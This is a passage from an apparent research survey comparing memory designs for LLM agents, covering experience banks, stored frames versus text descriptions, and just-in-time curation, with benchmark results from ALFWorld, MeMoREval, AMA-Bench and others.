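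The effect on success was much smaller. The tuned version won 97 games, the unlimited bank 95 and the newest 50 entries 94, with 95% confidence intervals of 92–99%, 89–98% and 88–97%. Comparing results on the same games with and without a bank gives slightly stronger evidence. With the tuned version, the agent won ten games that it lost without a bank, and lost one that it won without a bank, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). The gains from the unlimited bank (p = 0.065) and the newest 50 entries (p = 0.109) could be due to chance.

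Precision also seems to be a poor predictor of success. The agent won 47 of 50 held-out games with the unlimited bank, which had the highest precision (45.2%), and 49 with the tuned version, which had a precision of 29.2%. An entry about heating a potato counts as irrelevant to cleaning an apple, but it may still show the agent how to phrase its commands.

### When stored records are wrong

Wrong records do more harm when the agent copies them closely. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call "experience-following". Copying helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the program then stores the new output, the memory bank contains two copies of the mistake.

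None of the three agents works in a simulated home. The closest is AgentDriver, which predicts a car's path over the next three seconds from recorded driving data. For each prediction, the program retrieves one earlier case from the memory bank, so the model reads one example however large the bank is. The agent made 2,000 predictions with GPT-4o-mini, starting from a bank of 180 correct cases.

| What the program stored | Records at the end | Success |
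|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 180 | 40.5% |
| Every case | 2,125 | 32.5% |
| Cases that an LLM judged good | 1,161 | 37.0% |
| Cases close to the correct path | 1,178 | 50.9% |

The last two banks are almost the same size, but their success rates differ by 13.9 points, far more than chance would produce with 2,000 predictions. This is strong evidence that the quality of the records matters. The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it added nothing to its starting bank. It also did worse when the LLM judge chose what to store, because the judge accepted too many bad cases.

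Good records can also be redundant. When the program regularly deleted cases it had rarely retrieved, the best bank shrank from 1,178 records to 467 and success stayed at 50.9%. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting a case if the predictions that used it had been poor on average. This raised success slightly, to 51.8%, when predictions were judged against the correct paths. When the LLM judged them instead, success fell from 37.0% to 34.0%, because the judge sometimes removed useful cases. A household simulator avoids part of this problem because it reports whether the agent completed the task, but it doesn't report which actions were mistakes.

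Even a successful episode can mislead an agent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents ten past ALFWorld episodes similar to the current task. All ten had succeeded, but they used an older format for some commands. The researchers varied the length of this material and corrected the commands separately, so the two effects can be compared. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

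| What the agent read | Tokens | 14B success | 72B success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past episodes | 0 | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full episodes | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full episodes, cut to fit a limit | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full episodes, commands corrected | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Commands corrected, cut to fit a limit | About 1,500 | 70.9% | 83.6% |
| Commands corrected, condensed (MATE) | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
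| Corrected actions only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

For the smaller model, almost all the harm came from the outdated commands. Cutting the text by 87% raised success by only 3.0 points, while correcting 19 of the 877 lines without shortening the text raised it by 62.0. The larger model gained 11.2 points from the cut and 18.7 from the corrections. Its gain from the cut may not come from length alone, because a shorter excerpt also contains fewer outdated commands.

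The choice of what to keep still matters once the records are accurate. Of the two corrected memories of about 1,500 to 1,600 tokens, one kept whole episodes until it ran out of space. The other, MATE, fitted more episodes by condensing each into a series of actions, with what the agent saw before and after each one. MATE led by about ten points with both models. The observations added little, since the 290-token list of actions did almost as well.

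## When does dropping observations lose the task?

Dropping observations does the most damage when the agent doesn't yet know its task and can't look again at what it has forgotten. In most experiments where selective memory did well, the agent read its task at the first step and could reopen a cabinet if it forgot what was inside. In tests that remove both advantages, keeping everything mostly works better, although a model may still make poor use of the full history.

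### Choosing frames before the request

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) introduces MeMoREval, a benchmark of 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic. Each building has seven to nine rooms and 200 to 300 objects. A robot first follows a scripted tour while a memory system records what it observes, including events such as a mug going into a cabinet before the door closes. The agent then receives only a request, the name of the room it is in and access to the memory. It may have to answer a question, such as what was inside the wardrobe, or carry out an action, such as fetching the mug that a user said was theirs. For an action, it submits a complete plan, which the robot carries out without reporting back, so the agent can't search for the mug by opening one cabinet after another.

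The agent completed 3 of the 53 tasks without memory and all 53 with hand-written notes containing the relevant facts. Any failure with other forms of memory therefore comes from what the memory kept or how the agent used it.

The main experiments used Gemini 3.7 Flash and five memory systems. One was a plain transcript. In the other four, a language model called the writer turned the observations into records: named pages in a wiki, linked notes (A-MEM), extracted facts (Mem0), or the records of ObsMem, a system for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. In the standard set-up, the program also stored one camera frame per step, and the agent could look up frames by step number. In a variant, the writer chose which frames to store. The table covers 41 of the tasks, each run three times.

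| Memory system | Frames the writer kept | Success, all frames | Success, chosen frames | Success, no frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 8% | 63% | 46% | 38% |
| A-MEM | 55% | 72% | 62% | 36% |
| Mem0 | 25% | 66% | 58% | 36% |
| ObsMem | 49% | 67% | 63% | 36% |

Choosing frames lowered success in all four systems. The 17-point loss with the wiki is about 21 of 123 runs. The 4-point loss with ObsMem is about five runs and could be chance, but success also fell in the other three systems.

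The Mem0 writer discarded three quarters of the frames, but the remaining quarter still added 22 points, compared with 30 for the full set. A random quarter might have done nearly as well, since neighbouring frames often show the same objects. Wang and colleagues had no random control, and neither did the MemCtrl experiments.

The writers were also poorly equipped to choose which frames to store. They had instructions but no training, and they read a text list of detected objects instead of seeing the frames. The list left out colour and texture, so they couldn't tell which frame showed an orange mug. A gate that reads the image, as MemCtrl's does, might choose better. In a separate variant, the writers saw the images while the program stored every frame, and success stayed the same or fell by two to seven points. Seeing the images evidently didn't help them write better notes, but no variant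 had a writer that both saw the frames and chose which to store.

### Why a description commits too early

A designer could try to save space by replacing each frame with a written description. Wang and colleagues compared this with storing frames, and gave the agent the same text notes in every case. The spatial map in the table's last row lists each object's coordinates and what it is on or in. The table covers all 53 tasks and five memory systems, but the writing costs exclude the transcript, which has no writer.

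| What the agent could look up besides the notes | Task success | Writing cost per 1,000 steps | Reading cost per correct answer | Reasoning tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | $9.30 | 3.1 cents | 4,200 |
| Descriptions, up to 64 tokens | 56% | $11.08 | 3.8 cents | 4,000 |
| Descriptions, up to 256 tokens | 59% | $11.76 | 3.2 cents | 3,400 |
| Descriptions, up to 1,024 tokens | 60% | $12.09 | 3.0 cents | 3,300 |
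| Frames | 70% | $9.30 | 2.6 cents | 3,100 |
| Frames and a spatial map | 75% | $9.30 | 2.8 cents | 3,100 |

Suppose the robot passes a counter with several mugs. A description might record the mugs but not their colours, and the user may later ask for the orange one. To be safe, the description would have to include every property of every object and how the objects relate. Longer descriptions help little, since raising the limit from 64 to 1,024 tokens added only four points. If the robot stores the frame instead, the model can look for the colour after the user asks.

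The hand-written notes led to success on every task, so text can hold the necessary facts. But the people who wrote those notes knew what the agent would have to do. Having to choose what to record before knowing the task therefore explains the gap better than any general weakness of text.

The results by category mostly fit this explanation. Frames beat the longest descriptions by 18 points on tasks that depend on an object's appearance and by 13 points on finding objects. On tasks about user preferences, which depend on something the user said, the two scored the same. The spatial map helped most clearly with the layout of objects, where it added about ten points.

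The advantage of frames also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 55% of tasks with frames and 39% with the longest descriptions, while GLM 5.3 Flash completed 41% with frames and 45% with the descriptions. Each model wrote the descriptions it later read, so GLM may be better at describing images or worse at reading them. These figures come from one run with three of the memory systems. Frames plus the map scored highest with all three models.

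Keeping less information did not always reduce costs. Storing a frame requires no model call, while writing a description does, so descriptions raised the writing cost by 19% to 30%. They could also make reading more expensive. Each question cost about 2.7 cents with the shortest descriptions, 2.2 cents with the longest and 2.1 cents with frames, calculated by multiplying the cost per correct answer by the share of correct answers. With the shortest descriptions, the agent looked things up more often and reasoned for longer. Using only the notes cost the least per question, about 1.6 cents, but the agent got so many answers wrong that each correct one cost more than with frames. These figures cover model calls but not disk space, which is the main thing that discarding frames would save.

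### When the archive survives but the index doesn't

The plain transcript failed in the opposite way, because it showed the agent everything in order. When Wang and colleagues joined the tours from 10 or 11 tasks into one history and made all the requests at the end, the transcript's success rate fell from 68% to 28% with stored frames and from 28% to 2% with text alone.

The agent could read at most 20,000 characters of notes, perhaps 5,000 tokens. The joined transcript was longer, so the program cut the oldest part, including the step numbers that the agent needed to look up early frames. All the frames were still in storage, but the agent no longer had the numbers to request the early ones. The researchers chose this limit, which is far below what current models can read, so the collapse is evidence against truncation but little evidence about a full history that fits.

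When the histories grew, the wiki, A-MEM and Mem0 each stayed within one point of their earlier scores with frames. Their short notes seem to have worked as an index to the complete set of frames. ObsMem fell from 67% to 45%, so having a writer doesn't guarantee a good index.

### Questions about what an agent did

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on the records of agents doing household tasks, playing games, browsing the web, writing database queries, repairing software and researching questions. People wrote 2,496 questions about 208 records, 12 for each. Some ask what happened at a certain step, and others ask why an action was possible, how something changed, or which actions were part of a pointless loop. Each memory system processes a whole record before it sees any questions, then uses the resulting memory to answer them one at a time.

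The long-context baseline puts the record in the prompt. With Qwen3-32B as the model, it answered 51.8% of questions correctly. All 15 existing memory and retrieval systems scored lower, from 12.3% to 46.1%. The paper's own system, AMA-Agent, scored 57.2%. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 93% of a sample of 300.

Zhao and colleagues also gave some of these systems to an agent playing TextWorld, so that the memory had to support actions as well as answers. Qwen3-32B chose the actions in every case.

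| Memory | Questions answered correctly | TextWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 57.2% | 51.5% |
| Long context | 51.8% | 47.5% |
| HippoRAG | 44.8% | 27.5% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| MemoryBank | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 30.0% |

The long-context baseline did this well without always having the full record. Qwen3-32B reads at most 32,768 tokens, so when a record was too long, the program kept the beginning and the end and cut the middle. The ALFWorld records average about 26,000 tokens, so many of them fit, but the research records average 289,000. In a sample of 720 questions, 63% of the evidence came from the middle three fifths of the record, where the cuts fell. On artificial records of controlled length, the baseline got much worse beyond 32,000 tokens, where the program had to start cutting, while AMA-Agent held up as far as 128,000. The drop was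 therefore probably due more to missing text than to dilution.

A further test in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where the agent moves objects, separated information lost in storage from information lost in search. The model first read only the original turns that contained the answer, then what each memory system had stored about those turns, and finally what the system's own search returned.

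| Memory system | Original turns | Stored version of those turns | Stored version found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-MEM | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

MemoryBank, which summarises the record in chunks, lost 19 points in storage and one in search. HippoRAG2, which turns the record into a network of facts, lost nine points in storage and 16 in search. Even when the model read exactly the right turns, it got more than half the answers wrong, so a perfect memory would have fixed only part of the problem.

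Many of these systems come from work on conversations, where much of the text is filler. Mem0 extracted four facts from a short self-introduction by a man named John, including his liking for pizza and his dog's name, but none from 15 turns of a household episode. Mem0 instructed the model to look for lasting facts about people, which apparently excluded "toilet 1", the exact name an agent needs to walk to the toilet.

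AMA-Agent also summarises. A model reads each step and records the objects, their states and what caused each change, leaving out details that seem irrelevant. When those notes aren't enough, the agent can fetch neighbouring turns or write a short program to search the original record. In a sample of 200 questions, it fetched neighbouring turns for 10% and wrote a program for 23.5%. Removing these tools cut accuracy from 57% to 44%, below the long-context baseline. Replacing the agent's network of causes with ordinary retrieval had about the same effect, so AMA-Agent needed both the notes and the original record. Its four-point lead in TextWorld could be chance unless the test covered more than about 1,200 games.

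### Keeping everything is not the same as reading it

The case for dropping frames looks stronger when a model has to read them all at once. *FindingDory* (Yadav, Ali et al., 2025) used a similar two-phase design in Habitat, the simulator behind EB-Habitat. A scripted robot moves 2 to 11 objects around a home, producing 400 to 3,500 frames. The agent then gets an instruction, such as to go to an object it did not touch yesterday, and has to pick a frame that shows where to go.

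GPT-4o picked a suitable frame 27.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 25.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, the two model families used in the MemCtrl experiments, scored between 13% and 16%. An agent that read text summaries of the video instead of frames scored lowest.

Giving these models more frames didn't help and often made them worse. But when Yadav and colleagues trained a Qwen model to pick the right frames, its success rate rose to about 50%, and it did better when trained on longer videos. The extra frames evidently contained useful information that the untrained models couldn't extract. Recognising objects was not the main difficulty. When Gemini saw 50 to 150 frames from around the times the robot handled objects, it named 67% of the objects correctly.

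The results of MeMoREval and FindingDory are therefore compatible. In MeMoREval, the program stored every frame, but the agent looked at only the few it requested. In FindingDory, the model read a long series of frames in one prompt, so adding frames also added clutter. MemCtrl's full-history setup was more like FindingDory's, but used a weak model that had no training in reading long records.

### Keeping the evidence behind a lesson

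An experience bank has the same problem between episodes. The program usually condenses each finished episode into a lesson before the next tasks are known. The lesson also depends on a guess about which actions made the episode succeed or fail.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory bank. A language model judge compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. In 20% of all failures, the lesson was wrong. In others, the lesson was sound, but the agent used it in the wrong situation, misread it, or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to the bank in the remaining 48%.

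One incorrect lesson about ALFWorld's lamp tasks was that the task ends once the object is beside a lit lamp. The agent followed it and failed a task that it could solve unaided. The episode the lesson came from contradicted it, but the agent had only the lesson, so it couldn't check.

Lee and colleagues propose WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the episode it came from. They prompt the agent to open these when a lesson is too vague to act on, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. In the main comparison, another agent gets the same lessons without the records. Gain is the success rate on tasks the agent usually failed without a bank, and regression is the failure rate on tasks it usually solved without one.

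| | Average score, eight test sets | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | Gain over simply trying again | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bank | 79.5% | 94.3% | 0 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0% | 97.3% | 27 points | 6.5% |
| Lessons and their sources | 90.2% | 98.8% | 35 points | 4.5% |

The 9.7% regression without a bank comes from running the agent again, so it measures ordinary variation between runs. The agent regressed less with either kind of memory, so the lessons helped more than they harmed overall, and the records removed some of the remaining harm. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, which asks the agent to question its lessons. In the text worlds, the agent opened the records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

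### Condensing the record once the task arrives

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, remove the early lesson. Their system, JITMem, stores complete records of past episodes. When a new task arrives, the program retrieves episodes with similar task descriptions, and a second model, the curator, reads them alongside the task and writes a short note for the agent. The program then discards the note. Given the same past episode, the curator wrote about heating an object when the task was to put a hot potato in the fridge, and about checking the destination when the task was to put a newspaper on a sofa.

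The next table gives success rates with Qwen3-8B both acting and preparing the memory. ReasoningBank and SkillOS both condense episodes before storing them.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 9.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 55.7% | 11.4% |
| SkillOS, untrained | 53.1% | 13.6% |
| SkillOS, trained | 61.2% | 16.5% |
| JITMem, untrained | 60.5% | 11.7% |
| JITMem, trained | 77.4% | 32.8% |

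On WebShop, the untrained curator did no better than competing methods, even though it waited to see the task before selecting from the raw records. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, however, untrained JITMem completed 61.0% of tasks, compared with 41.0% for SkillOS. A small model may need training before it can pick out the relevant information from raw records.

That training avoids the delay that makes a memory gate hard to train. The curator writes eight different notes for a task, the agent tries the task with each, and the notes that worked better than average are rewarded. Each note is used only for the current task, so the result is direct feedback on the note. When the curator wasn't given the new task, the trained system's success fell by up to 11.4 points on ALFWorld and 10.4 on WebShop.

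Zhou and colleagues tested early condensing directly by replacing the stored records with ReasoningBank's lessons and leaving the rest of the untrained system unchanged. Success on WebShop fell by 6.8 to 8.2 points, depending on the model used as the agent. On ALFWorld, where tasks are repetitive, it fell by only 1.7 to 2.9 points, close to the variation between runs.

Some selection before storage did help. JITMem stores only episodes that a language model judges successful. Also storing failures, labelled as such, lowered success by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Judging whether an episode went well doesn't depend much on the next task, unlike judging which of its details will matter.

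The notes were also short. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 read 9,800 tokens per task with JITMem, compared with 9,000 without memory and 19,700 with ReasoningBank. These counts exclude the stored records that the curator reads, so the total saving is smaller.

### Known tasks and second looks

Choosing which observations to keep is easier when an agent knows its task, even if its memory gate doesn't take the instruction as input. An agent looking for an apple goes to places where apples might be, so its route already filters what it sees. MeMoREval's scripted tour doesn't filter observations this way, because the robot passes the mug, the wardrobe and the storybooks before anyone has mentioned them.

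Discarding the wrong observation also does less harm when the agent can look again. Suppose a discarded view has a 10% chance of mattering, and the agent would need four extra steps to see it again. Discarding it then adds 0.4 steps on average, and a 30-step episode usually has room for that. If the agent can't look again, discarding the view means a 10% chance of failing the task. The risk grows when an answer depends on several observations, as it did for 72% of the sampled AMA-Bench questions. If an answer needs three observations and the memory keeps each one independently with probability 0.5, it keeps all three only 12.5% of the time.

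MemCtrl's gains came under the easier conditions, where the instruction was in the prompt and the agent could search the house again. They don't conflict with the losses in MeMoREval, but they also don't show that the gate would keep what the next user needs, since its training rewarded only the current task.

Selective memory can still lower an agent's score when the agent knows its task. In AMA-Bench's TextWorld test, the agent was playing the game and could revisit rooms, yet four of the five memory systems scored 10 to 20 points below the long context. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores of MemoryBank and Mem0 to compression, which loses the exact state of the game. They attribute the low scores of HippoRAG and retrieval by meaning to similarity search, which they say is unreliable when each step depends on earlier ones. HiAgent's agent also knew its task but did worse on Tyreworld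 when it couldn't reopen old subgoals, although that difference may amount to a single task.

By contrast, the Memo agent of Gupta and colleagues compressed its history without knowing which object it would have to find next, and it did better than an agent with a full history. But it had trained on many such requests, so it could learn that object positions were worth keeping, and it could search the house again if its summaries failed. MeMoREval's requests cover colours, counts, positions, hidden contents and things people said, and its memory writers had no training from which to learn which of these would come up.
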